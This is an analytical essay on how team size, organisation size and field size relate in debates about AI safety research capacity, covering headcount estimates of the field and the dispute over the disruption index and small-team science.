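# Team size and field size in arguments about AI safety research capacity

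## Teams, organisations and the field as separate counts

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm that nobody intended. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the technical side, covers, among other things, how to make a system follow instructions, how to give it acceptable values, and how to get useful work out of a system that may be trying to sabotage that work. Some counts of the field also include policy and governance research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, employ safety researchers, as do non-profits such as Redwood Research, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and university groups such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell's at MIT. A few researchers work alone. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical part of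 the field at about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a measure that counts two half-time researchers as one.

A well-known result from the study of science looks like a reason not to fund more AI safety researchers. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019) reported that small teams tend to produce disruptive work, which later papers cite without citing what it built on, while large teams tend to develop ideas already in circulation. The result is disputed. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) attributes it largely to measurement, while *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) defends it. If the result holds, there is still the question of whether evidence about team size shows how large the field should be.

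People use "small team" to mean four co-authors, an institute of thirty, or all of the few hundred researchers in a young field, so the phrase alone may not make clear which group a writer means.

### The units

A team is the people who jointly carry out one piece of research, and team size is the number of people in it. Citation data do not record who worked with whom, so citation studies count the authors listed on a paper instead. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), the preprint of the small-teams study, counts authors for papers and inventors for patents. For software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, it counts only "core" members, those who made more edits than the project's average contributor. Forty people who each fixed something in a code base might therefore count as a team of six, even though they would count as forty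 on an author list. Team size can be as small as one, since a solo author also carries out a piece of research, and has no obvious upper limit. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) treats both a pair of colleagues and a massive multi-party collaboration as science teams.

A working group is a standing set of colleagues who move together from one project to the next, usually under one lead. *Multiple Team Membership*, a theoretical model by O'Leary, Mortensen and Woolley of people who sit on several teams at once, offers a usable test of who belongs: members share responsibility and reward for the outcome, and they recognise one another as members. An adviser who reads a draft fails that test but may well be named on the paper. Where a group works on one thing at a time and signs its papers as a whole, the group and the author list are the same people,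 and "team" can refer to both. The two can also differ. For example, Arb Research lists OpenAI's named safety teams and then notes that one of the company's papers, on "persona features" inside a language model, had a distinct author list.

An organisation is a body that employs researchers, and it may contain one team or many. Companies complicate the count by calling whole departments teams. Arb Research names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to model welfare, and any of these could contain several teams in the sense above. The boundaries between organisations can also be unclear. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor's remarks on several weeks spent mapping the field's organisations, mentions the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which manages research expenses for 26 participating groups. A list could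 count the initiative and these groups as one organisation or as 27.

A research agenda is a line of work with shared assumptions and methods. An organisation can follow several agendas and share each of them with many other organisations. The number of agendas depends on who classifies the work. Arb Research distinguishes about 70, while Open Philanthropy (2025), a large funder of the field, divided the technical work it wanted to support into 21 research areas.

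The field is everyone who does the kind of research in question, and field size is the number of those people. The hard part is counting each person only once. The contractor who did the mapping found the same person listed in a senior position at four organisations, so adding up staff lists would count that person four times. A total in FTEs is a different quantity, because 600 FTEs could be 600 people working full time or 1,200 working half time.

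### How the counts fit together

If every researcher belongs to exactly one team, the counts obey a simple identity:

field size = number of teams × average team size

or, in symbols, N = T × s. It is plain arithmetic and holds for any field, good or bad.

Fields with the same average team size can distribute their researchers very differently. A field of 600 people in 120 teams has an average team size of five, whether it has 120 teams of five or 119 teams of four and one team of 124. In the second case, the average researcher works in a team of about 29, because so many researchers are in the large team. "Teams in this field are small" would then describe every team but one, although about a fifth of the researchers work in that team.

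The assumption that each person belongs to only one team is also unrealistic. O'Leary and colleagues cite surveys in which at least 65 percent of knowledge workers, and in one case almost 95 percent, were on more than one team at a time. At the chip maker Intel, 28 percent were on five or more. These surveys are about two decades old and cover many kinds of office work, so the percentages may not apply to AI safety, but academics commonly run several collaborations at once.

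The repair is to count memberships. Let m be the average number of teams per person, which is how O'Leary and colleagues define the level of multiple membership. Adding up memberships person by person gives N × m. Adding them up team by team gives T × s. The two totals must agree, so

N × m = T × s, and therefore N = T × s ÷ m.

If the same 600 researchers work in teams of five but each person belongs to two teams, they hold 1,200 memberships, which makes 240 teams. The number of teams has doubled without any new hires, but each team gets less time. O'Leary and colleagues assume that a person's working hours are roughly fixed, so every extra membership takes time from the others. If people split their weeks evenly, each team of five in this example gets the working time of two and a half people.

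The length of the counting period makes a similar difference. Citation data cover years, so a working group of five that publishes four papers in a year appears as four teams. If all 120 groups do this, they produce 480 papers with five authors each. Multiplying 480 by five gives 2,400, which is four times the number of people in the field, and dividing by m = 4 gives the correct 600. A count of papers per year is therefore a poor substitute for a count of working groups, and a worse one for a count of people.

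It is easy to overlook m when reading a published ratio of authors to papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of co-authorship, reports 3.2 authors per paper. If this ratio counts each author once, it is N ÷ T, which equals s ÷ m by the identity, so the average team size is 3.2 × m, not 3.2. About 22 percent of authors in the same data appear on more than one paper, so m is at least 1.22 and the average team has at least 3.9 members. The average could be considerably higher, since some of those authors will have written five or ten papers.

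### Growth by more teams and growth by larger teams

The identity also shows what can happen when a field grows. With m held fixed, the growth factor of the field is the growth factor of the number of teams multiplied by the growth factor of team size. Start with 600 researchers in 120 teams of five, one team per person, and double the field to 1,200. The doubling alone does not determine what the new field looks like:

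| Researchers | Teams | People per team | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 5 | starting point |
| 1,200 | 240 | 5 | twice as many teams |
| 1,200 | 120 | 10 | teams twice as large |
| 1,200 | 150 | 8 | 25% more teams, each 60% larger |
| 1,200 | 400 | 3 | many more teams, each smaller |

A field of 120 teams of five can double in size by adding 120 more teams of five or by enlarging each existing team to ten. Adding teams leaves each researcher with four teammates and creates 120 new groups, whereas enlarging teams gives each researcher nine teammates but creates no new group to try a different idea. A finding about team size applies directly only to the move from five to ten, because team size doesn't change when the field goes from 120 teams to 240. In the last row of the table, the field doubles while the teams get smaller, so someone who firmly believed in small teams could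 welcome that expansion for that reason.

Larger author lists have been part of how research fields grow. The Conversation, in its account of the small-teams study, reports a rise from about one author per paper in 1913 to an average of 5.4 in 2013, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds the average rising over time in all five of the AI subfields it compares. It is therefore understandable that people think of a growing field and growing teams as one process.

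However, author lists can lengthen without any working group gaining a member. By the identity, if the numbers of people and papers are fixed, s rises exactly when m rises, that is, when researchers put their names on more of one another's papers. A rising average could reflect larger teams, a looser custom about who gets credit, or, most likely, some of each, and the average alone cannot distinguish between them.

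### Cases where the counts disagree

A company department of 300 people who work in groups of five has 60 teams, with an average team size of five. An outsider who sees only the headcount is likely to mistake it for one large team. If all 300 people were running a single experiment together, as happens in particle physics, the team size would be 300. The only way to find out is to ask who does research with whom. If all 60 groups need the same director's approval before starting a project, they are still 60 teams, but calling them 60 independent teams would overstate their independence.

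Suppose a field consists of 100 organisations with four people each, all following the same agenda. The field looks highly dispersed when counted by employer or by team, but it is pursuing only one approach. If the organisations share a wrong assumption, such as that a certain kind of test reliably detects deception in a model, much of the work of all 400 people loses its value at once. In this case, the number of organisations or teams is misleading if read as the number of different approaches.

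Research agendas vary greatly in how many people work on them. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means nudging a model towards better behaviour by optimising its output. Its estimate for unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model, is 10 to 50. Counting agendas and giving each equal weight would therefore give a very misleading picture of where people work. The 300-person department could easily contain more agendas than the hundred small organisations do, which is a reason not to treat the number of employers as a measure of variety.

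A paper with 40 authors from twelve organisations is harder to classify, because its author count, the number citation studies rely on, may not match the size of the team. Perhaps four people designed and ran the experiments and the other 36 supplied data, comments or a test case. Most of those 36 would then fail O'Leary and colleagues' test for team membership, and the author list would overstate the team's size about tenfold. If all 40 did depend on one another's work, they form a single team of 40, even though twelve organisations employ them.

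On either reading, the paper adds nobody to the field. If all forty authors already belong to five-person teams at their own organisations in the earlier example of 600 researchers, the paper raises the number of teams from 120 to 121 and the number of memberships from 600 to 640. Average team size, measured by author lists, rises from 5 to about 5.3, while field size stays at 600. Adding up each organisation's output would count the paper twelve times.

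### The fallacy of composition

Lander University's *Fallacy of Composition* defines the fallacy as reasoning that because the parts of something have a certain characteristic, the whole must have it too. Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad arguments, gives the example of arguing that the human body is invisible because its cells are.

Some inferences from part to whole are valid. For example, if every part of a thing is visible, the thing is visible. Fallacy Files borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "expansive" for a property that passes from all the parts to the whole. The argument is valid when the property is expansive; otherwise its form does not support the conclusion, though the conclusion might be true for some other reason. Lander University allows that in science such inferences are sometimes useful for suggesting hypotheses to test.

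A field made up of small teams is not necessarily small. If every team has five members, the field may have 600 members or 60,000. However, if every team follows a given agenda and nobody works outside a team, the whole field follows that agenda. It is less clear whether a field of disruptive teams is itself disruptive. Each team could write papers that displace earlier work while the field as a whole kept returning to the same few ideas. Finding out whether this happens requires evidence about fields.

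## How many people and organisations work on AI safety

In the most recent broad count of the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were doing technical AI safety work and about 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) were about 300 and 100. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Extrapolating the 21 percent annual growth that McAleese fitted to his technical data gives about 730 technical FTEs by September 2026.

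### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed every organisation he could find, estimated the FTEs at each and added them up. For each estimate, he checked the organisation's team page, LinkedIn profile and publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". His technical table has 604 FTEs at 66 active organisations, although he gives 67 organisations in the text. His non-technical table has 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, but in the text he gives 500 at 49.

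The 2022 post defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes subjects such as self-driving cars and biased algorithms. It uses "researcher" for anyone who does this work, including engineers and analysts, but the non-technical table includes many people who would not normally be called researchers. Its largest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50 FTEs, and the campaign group Pause AI has 20. The rows that McAleese labels "research" account for only 161 of the table's 489 FTEs. An estimate of research capacity should probably add about 160 FTEs to the 604 technical ones, rather than all 489. Even the 604 includes 20 at MATS, a training programme for new researchers.

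The 2025 list also misses some people. McAleese's 2022 table had an "Other" row for independent researchers, trainees and graduate students, which accounted for 80 of his 277 technical researchers. The 2025 table has no such row, though it lists a couple of individuals by name. It also leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time, and McAleese acknowledges that large organisations could have many of them.

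One reader of the 2025 post noticed that McAleese keeps raising his figures for past years. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and he now estimates more than 100. The reader suggested that the true number today might therefore be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current figure, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed how he estimates headcounts in earlier years. Only the added organisations are a sign of undercounting, so the suggested correction is likely too large, though I doubt anyone would argue that the list is complete.

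### How large the organisations are

The technical organisations in McAleese's 2025 table have a mean of 9.2 FTEs and a median of five. A few large employers raise the mean. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50 FTEs, Anthropic has 40, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has 31. Google DeepMind and Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, have 30 each. These five employ 30 percent of the total, and the largest ten employ 48 percent. Of the 66 organisations, 38 have five FTEs or fewer, and they account for about a fifth of the people. The average researcher works at an organisation of about 20 FTEs, four times the median. The non-technical organisations are slightly larger, with a mean of 10.9 FTEs and a median of eight.

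These figures are the sizes of whole organisations, and McAleese did not collect data on how each one divides its staff into teams. The median of five is therefore no evidence that AI safety research already happens in small teams.

### More organisations or larger ones

McAleese reports that the number of technical organisations grew by 24 percent a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21 percent. If both figures are right, the average organisation shrank by about 2.4 percent a year (1.21 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.976), so the field grew entirely by adding organisations.

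His method would produce this kind of result regardless of how the organisations' headcounts changed. He gives each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind opened in 2010, so it enters the 2010 total with the same 30 safety FTEs that it has in 2025. The average can therefore change only when an organisation opens or closes. It falls from 11.2 FTEs for the five organisations active in 2015 to 9.2 for the 66 active in 2025, which shows only that organisations founded later tend to be smaller today.

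The assumption of constant headcounts also inflates the figures for the early years. The table implies 110 technical FTEs in 2017, but 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people in the whole field that year. A reader who remembered 2015 objected that the figure of about 50 for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed, saying the constant headcounts were the reason.

In his 2022 post, he instead assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its current size, and he got the opposite result. He found that the number of organisations grew 14 percent a year and the number of researchers 28 percent, which implies that the average organisation grew about 12 percent a year. But this model assumes from the start that organisations grow. We therefore can't use either series to tell whether the average organisation has grown.

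Comparing the two lists directly is more informative. The table below leaves out the 80 people in the "Other" row of 2022, since they belonged to none of the listed organisations.

| Technical organisations | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 active on both lists | 164 | 215 | +51 |
| 5 active on the 2022 list only | 33 | 0 | −33 |
| 21 founded by 2022 but missing from that list | not counted | 151 | +151 |
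| 29 founded in 2023 or later | 0 | 238 | +238 |
| Total | 197 | 604 | +407 |

Organisations founded since 2023 added 238 FTEs, while the 16 that appear on both lists added 51. The average size of an organisation barely changed, from 9.4 FTEs in 2022 to 9.2 in 2025, even though the number of organisations listed rose from 21 to 66. Part of that rise comes from better coverage, because the 21 organisations in the third row already existed in 2022. Their 151 FTEs are therefore weak evidence of growth in the field. Matching organisations by name could also count a renamed group as a new one.

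The growth among the 16 is also very uneven. Anthropic grew from 15 to 40 FTEs and Apart Research from 4 to 30, which together account for the entire net increase of 51. The other 14 had 145 FTEs in both 2022 and 2025, as gains at some cancelled losses at others. Apart's 2025 figure is also uncertain, because an earlier version of the 2025 table listed it twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, until a reader pointed out the duplicate.

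I would not read much into the change at any single organisation. In 2022, McAleese gave 95 percent ranges of 5 to 60 for DeepMind and 5 to 50 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, so the centre's fall from 25 to 10 could easily be a revised guess rather than a loss of staff. Recorded closures can also mislead. The technical list shows the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, as closing in 2024, but the non-technical list includes it as an advocacy group founded that year.

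On these lists, the field grew mainly by adding organisations. The main weakness in this conclusion is that McAleese's estimates are hardest to check for the AI companies. He estimates that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 85 technical safety FTEs in total in 2025. If the real figure were about 270 and the 2022 estimates were right, growth inside existing organisations would equal growth from new ones. Even then, teams might not have become larger.

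### Where to draw the boundary

How many people work on AI safety depends at least as much on who belongs in the field as on how carefully anyone counts. McAleese's two tables give very different totals under different boundaries:

| Who counts | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Everyone on both lists | 1,093 |
| Technical list plus non-technical rows labelled "research" | 765 |
| Technical list | 604 |
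| Technical list without university groups | about 470 |
| Technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 |
| Technical rows labelled "agent foundations" or "theoretical" | 12 |

Of McAleese's totals, the non-technical one has probably been the most sensitive to which people and organisations he counted. In 2022, a commenter argued that about 55 was more accurate than his figure at the time, partly because many staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, work on other things. McAleese kept the Center at 10 FTEs then and lists it at 20 now. The 2025 list also includes ten organisations that opened before 2022 but were not on the earlier list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. These ten account for 107 of the 489 non-technical FTEs, so the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work comes partly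 from a wider definition.

Academics are hard to count for a different reason. University groups on the technical list have about 130 FTEs, but a list of groups misses the professor who has one student working on AI safety and four working on something else. Suppose 1,000 machine learning academics each spend a tenth of their time on problems that matter for safety. Including them would add 1,000 people to the field but only 100 FTEs. It is also possible to overcount. One commenter on the 2022 post said that many people on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's website did no AI safety research, though "definitely more than 5" did.

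McAleese mostly inferred company staff numbers from published research agendas and papers, and he included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. One reader was surprised at how low the results were, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people rather than McAleese's 30. The survey by Arb Research also suggests that his company figures are low. It names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, so McAleese's 40 FTEs there would average about three per team. Arb's figure for iterative alignment alone is more than 500 FTEs, nearly as high as McAleese's for all technical safety research. The two presumably define safety research differently, and a broad definition could add several hundred company employees to his total.

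People still cite an older figure when arguing about how neglected the field is. In March 2023, the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. He added that OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people, had about seven members. The 300 came from McAleese's 2022 estimate, so Aschenbrenner's figure is not independent support for it. The 100,000 is a very broad count of everyone in machine learning. McAleese had said in a note to his 2022 post that his own count of researchers advancing AI capabilities would be "far lower", because he would include only those who advance the state of the art. The technical count is now about 600, so the ratio is mainly of historical interest.

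The narrowest definition of the field counts only people who work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) argued in *PSA*, a short post from June of that year, that almost nobody does this. They list the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working independently. They class much of the field's other work, including tests of dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and policy, as indirect. They give no headcounts, but McAleese's rows for agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal agent would reason) and theoretical research are a rough proxy. Those rows total only 12 FTEs and include nobody at DeepMind.

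A reply under *PSA* estimated that "a few hundred people" were doing direct alignment work, counting research on supervising models whose work people cannot easily check, on how training generalises to new situations, and on interpretability. The disagreement is mostly about whether methods developed on today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. If they will, there is little reason to exclude the people developing them. Another commenter made the case for the narrow count, arguing that what works now is weak evidence of what will work on superintelligence. On that view, hundreds of researchers drop out of the total. A third commenter objected that the post included the Alignment Research Center's speculative work on interpretability but left out people extending existing methods. Nguyen and peterbarnett later added a note calling their original title "unnecessarily provocative"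 and saying that they had no strong view on exactly where the line should go.

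## What the small-teams finding measured and whether it holds

Counts of people and organisations cannot show whether small teams do different work from large ones. The best-known evidence comes from author lists and citations across all of science. Wu and colleagues scored each paper with the disruption index, which depends only on what later papers cite, and compared the scores by number of authors. Most of the dispute over their finding is about the properties of this index.

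### How the disruption index works

To score a paper, called the focal paper, one sorts later papers by what they cite. F is the number that cite the focal paper and none of its references. B is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper. The score is

D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The disruption index is 1 if every later paper cites the focal paper but none of its references, and −1 if every later paper cites both the focal paper and at least one of its references.

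Suppose F is 10, B is 5 and R is 5. The score is (10 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.25, so the paper counts as moderately disruptive. Now suppose the same paper had a longer reference list. The same 15 later papers cite it, but three of the ten that cite none of its original references cite one of the added ones. F drops to 7 and B rises to 8. Another 20 papers cite the added references but not the paper itself, which raises R from 5 to 25. The score becomes (7 − 8) ÷ 40 = −0.025, so the paper counts as very slightly developmental, although its content and the papers citing it are the same.

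Moving three papers from F to B would by itself take the score from 0.25 to −0.05. The increase in R then halves it to −0.025. A larger R always brings a score closer to zero, so adding references to a paper can lower a positive score but never raise it.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the index with two physics papers that have similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced a model of self-organised criticality, and most later papers that cite it do not cite its references. The 1987 paper scores 0.86, in the top 1 percent. A 1995 paper reported the creation, in a gas of sodium atoms, of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted in 1925. Later papers almost always cite it alongside Bose and Einstein, so it scores −0.58, in the bottom 3 percent. Wolfgang Ketterle won a Nobel Prize for that work in 2001, so a very low score does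 not mean the research is poor.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the index captures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. A paper that cites only obscure work has little to displace and can score highly without changing much, so a high score does not measure originality in general either.

Most scores are very close to zero. Review articles average −0.0009, which puts them at the 46th percentile, while the research they review averages 0.0008, at the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1 therefore covers 31 percentiles. Wu and colleagues report most of their results in percentiles, and their critics object to that choice.

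### The 2019 results

Wu and colleagues collected 42 million journal articles from the Web of Science, a citation database, along with 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects from GitHub. They could calculate scores for only about 24.2 million of the articles, 2.5 million of the patents and 26,900 of the software projects. For software, they counted copying another project's code to build on it as a citation.

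As teams grew from one member to 50, the average disruption percentile fell by 70 points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. The 2017 preprint gives these drops as percentages, a different measure, and the published version corrects them to percentiles.

Teams of one to ten produce 98 percent of articles. Within that range, small and large teams differ most clearly among the most disruptive papers, with 8.6 percent of solo papers in the top 5 percent for disruption, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. Larger teams do better on citations, and ten-author papers were 50 percent more likely to be among the 5 percent most cited. Small teams also cited older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

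These figures leave out papers that nobody cited, which matters because solo papers go uncited much more often. In the data behind *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, by Junming Huang and Yu Xie, 39 percent of solo papers have no citations, compared with 14.5 percent of papers with ten or more authors. Applying those rates to the 2019 figures would lower the share of highly disruptive papers from 8.6 to about 5.2 percent for solo authors and from 1.4 to about 1.2 percent for teams of ten. Solo authors would still be well ahead, but by less than in the published figures. This is only a rough check, because the two studies used different databases.

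The pattern held in every period that Wu and colleagues examined and in about 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings. The Web of Science data cover only journals, so the study missed much of that work. Fewer than 1 percent of the journal articles classed as artificial intelligence had more than six authors, which left little evidence about large AI teams. Much technical AI safety research appears at machine learning conferences or only online, so the finding is weakest for the publications most relevant here.

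The results for patents and software also have weaknesses. Wu and colleagues used the citations that patent applicants supplied and excluded those that examiners added, because examiners tend to cite competing inventions rather than the ones an inventor built on. The exclusion is sensible, but the result depends on it. With examiners' citations from 2009, the preprint shows disruption rising with team size. In the software data, 69 percent of projects have the maximum score of 1, so the index doesn't distinguish between most of them.

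### Comparing the same scientists in different teams

Scientists who join large teams may differ from those who work alone, so Wu and colleagues compared each scientist's papers with the same scientist's other papers (author fixed effects), controlling for publication year and broad field. Disruption still fell as the same people moved into larger teams, and they conclude that most of the difference occurs within individual careers. The preprint, which used a smaller set of Google Scholar profiles, put the within-career share at about two-thirds.

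The preprint also shows that the effect is small in raw scores. Each additional author is associated with a drop of 0.00018 in the same scientist's score. Nine additional authors would lower it by about 0.0016, roughly the gap between review articles and the research they review. A drop of that size could move a paper by about 30 percentiles, but it is less than a thousandth of the index's full range.

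The same scientist may still do different kinds of work in different teams. A chemist might write a theoretical note alone and then join nine colleagues on a set of measurements. To test one version of this concern, Wu and colleagues separated papers with figures, which are more often empirical, from papers without them. Disruption fell as team size increased in both groups. They also got similar results when they controlled for each paper's specific topic, based on its title and abstract, instead of its broad field. They acknowledge in the preprint that such controls may miss detailed differences between projects.

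Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that most of the difference "appears to emerge as a consequence of team size itself". This is a cautious causal claim based on observational data, in which scientists were not randomly assigned to teams.

The study did not test what happens when a field gains or loses researchers. Its regressions control for field and year, so they compare, say, a solo chemistry paper from 1990 with a ten-author chemistry paper from 1990. Because the number of chemists is the same for both papers, the comparison cannot show whether chemistry would have produced more or less disruptive work that year with twice as many chemists. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, examined large fields separately with Johan Chu.

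### Reference lists and citation windows

The worked example above shows a known weakness of the index, its sensitivity to the length of the reference list. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) reviews this and related problems. Another problem is that if a paper cites a few classics, later papers are likely to cite those classics anyway, which raises B even if the paper is disruptive. One variant of the index therefore disregards later papers that cite the focal paper and only one to four of its references.

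Another problem is citation inflation, the growth in the number of citations that new papers add each year. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes how it could create a false link between team size and disruption. Teams grew over the six decades the 2019 study covers, while citation inflation pushed disruption scores down, so large teams and low scores would occur together even if team size made no difference. However, Wu and colleagues also found that disruption fell as team size grew within separate periods and after controlling for publication year, so a shared trend over time can't explain all of the decline. Large and small teams might still have different citation habits in the same year.

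Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, controlled for these habits with a regression that compared papers of different team sizes while holding reference-list length, citation count and publication year fixed. With these controls, disruption rose slightly with team size. Papers with 25 authors scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers with two, a difference they describe as "at the level of noise". The result is therefore better evidence against a meaningful small-team advantage than for a large-team advantage.

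They also criticise the use of percentiles, which makes tiny differences in the index look large. The objection is fair for the headline drop of 70 points. It applies less to the finding that solo papers are about six times as likely as ten-author papers to be in the top 5 percent, since that compares how often teams produce unusually disruptive work rather than small differences between averages.

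Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defend the original finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They list 13 variables that the 2019 study had checked, including discipline, journal, topic and self-citation. Reference-list length is not among them, so the critics had identified a real gap. Lin, Li and Wu agree that it should be accounted for but argue that Petersen and colleagues counted citations over too short a period. Petersen and colleagues' regressions used only the first five years after publication. Small teams' papers often gain recognition late, so a short window could miss much of their influence.

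To test this, Lin, Li and Wu fitted the same regression to about 1.9 million papers from six publication years between 1995 and 2019, following citations until 2020. They reproduced the positive relationship for papers from 2015, which had five years of citations. The turning point came at ten years, and over 20 and 25 years larger teams had lower scores, even with reference-list length and citation count held fixed. They found the same reversal in a more flexible model that estimates a separate effect for each team size.

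This design has a weakness, because the papers with longer windows are also older. Lin, Li and Wu therefore scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 with both a short and a long window, and the reversal appeared again. They describe the long window as 20 years, but the citations in their other tests stop in 2020, which would allow only 15. Either way, the comparison is good evidence that the window matters in this regression.

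### The one-reference index

In October 2026, Huang and Xie re-examined the question with 47 million papers. They found that the standard index, unadjusted, declined with team size as it had in the 2019 study, for citation windows from two to 30 years. *SciSciNet*, a public database of scientific publications, had already shown the same pattern across 48.6 million of them. The raw pattern is easy to reproduce, and the disagreement is about its cause.

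Huang and Xie attribute it largely to reference lists. In their data, the average score falls steeply as lists lengthen, turns negative at about 11 references, is lowest at about 30 and then stays near zero. The score differs much less between team sizes than between short and long lists.

They then shuffled the citation links at random while keeping each paper's numbers of citations and references nearly unchanged. This removed any real information about which papers were disruptive, yet the average score still fell by 0.0141 as reference lists lengthened, about 85 percent of the 0.0165 fall in the real data. However, shuffling also eliminates nearly all cases in which a later paper cites both the focal paper and its references, so B stays close to zero and the average score never turns negative. The test shows that long reference lists move scores towards zero, but it cannot show that the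 negative scores of papers such as the Bose–Einstein one are artefacts.

The explanation also requires large teams to have longer reference lists. Over the whole dataset they generally do, but the averages in Huang and Xie's supplement show that solo papers had the longest lists of any team size, on average, in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. In the 1980s, solo papers averaged 24.7 references, four-author papers 20.1 and papers with ten or more authors 22.3. Solo papers are also unusually common among those with very few references, where the index is highest. The explanation therefore depends on these very short lists, and the claim that large teams cite more is not enough to support it.

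#### Deleting references

Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until the distribution of reference-list lengths matched that of solo papers. They then recalculated the standard index, and larger teams now scored higher with every citation window they tried.

This result comes from deleting references, which is different from finding papers that had short lists to begin with. Suppose the deletion removes Bose's and Einstein's papers from the reference list of the 1995 experiment. Many later papers that cited all three would move from B to F, and an experiment that confirmed an old prediction would appear to have displaced it. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores mechanically, and they apply it only to papers with more than one author. They argue that the direction of the relationship is still informative even though the scores are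 not comparable. That is reasonable if the longer lists mostly contain incidental references, but less so if they contain more of the work the paper depends on.

#### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie's other solution is a new measure, the one-reference disruption index, or 1D. It takes a single reference, r, and calculates

(Fᵣ − Bᵣ) ÷ (Fᵣ + Bᵣ + Rᵣ)

Here Fᵣ counts later papers that cite the focal paper but not r, Bᵣ counts those that cite both, and Rᵣ counts those that cite only r. The final score is the average over the focal paper's references, and Huang and Xie estimate that average from 30 random draws. Adding a reference no longer adds all the papers that cite it to one large denominator.

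Under 1D, the average score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The increase appears in the health, life, physical and social sciences and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. Its size is less certain, because the main text implies a rise of 0.06 but a figure caption in the supplement gives 0.019. The standard deviation of scores across papers is about 0.15, so the rise is either about two-fifths or one-eighth of a standard deviation.

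Huang and Xie tested the new measure on papers that experts had already recognised as important, including papers linked to Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and Lasker Awards. They calculated how often each index ranks a randomly chosen recognised paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Across six collections, 1D is right 94 to 98 percent of the time. The standard index ranges from 79 percent for Turing Award papers to 26 percent for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, and its figure for computer science papers that won "test of time" awards is 55 percent.

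### Why prize-winning papers are a poor test

Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, arguing, partly from case studies of Nobel Prizes, that 1D misclassifies developmental work as disruptive. A high score for the Bose–Einstein paper would be such an error. The experiment confirmed a prediction made 70 years earlier, and later papers usually cite that prediction with it, so a measure of displacement should give it a low score.

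An invented example shows how sharply the two indices can disagree. Suppose a focal paper has ten references and 100 later papers cite it. Each later paper also cites exactly one of the ten references, with ten papers citing each reference, and no other paper cites any of the references. The standard index is −1 because every later paper cites both the focal paper and one of its references. But for any single reference, 90 of the later papers cite the focal paper without it and only ten cite both, so the 1D score is (90 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.8.

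In this example, the 1D score also depends on the number of references. With four references it would be 0.5, and with 20 it would be 0.9. Lin, Yang and Wu also object that 1D is sensitive to the length of the reference list. Huang and Xie report that average 1D rises with list length over much of the range. They suggest that the rise might be real, because papers with longer lists may relate differently to earlier work. They also show that list length alone cannot identify the recognised papers, so 1D measures more than the number of references.

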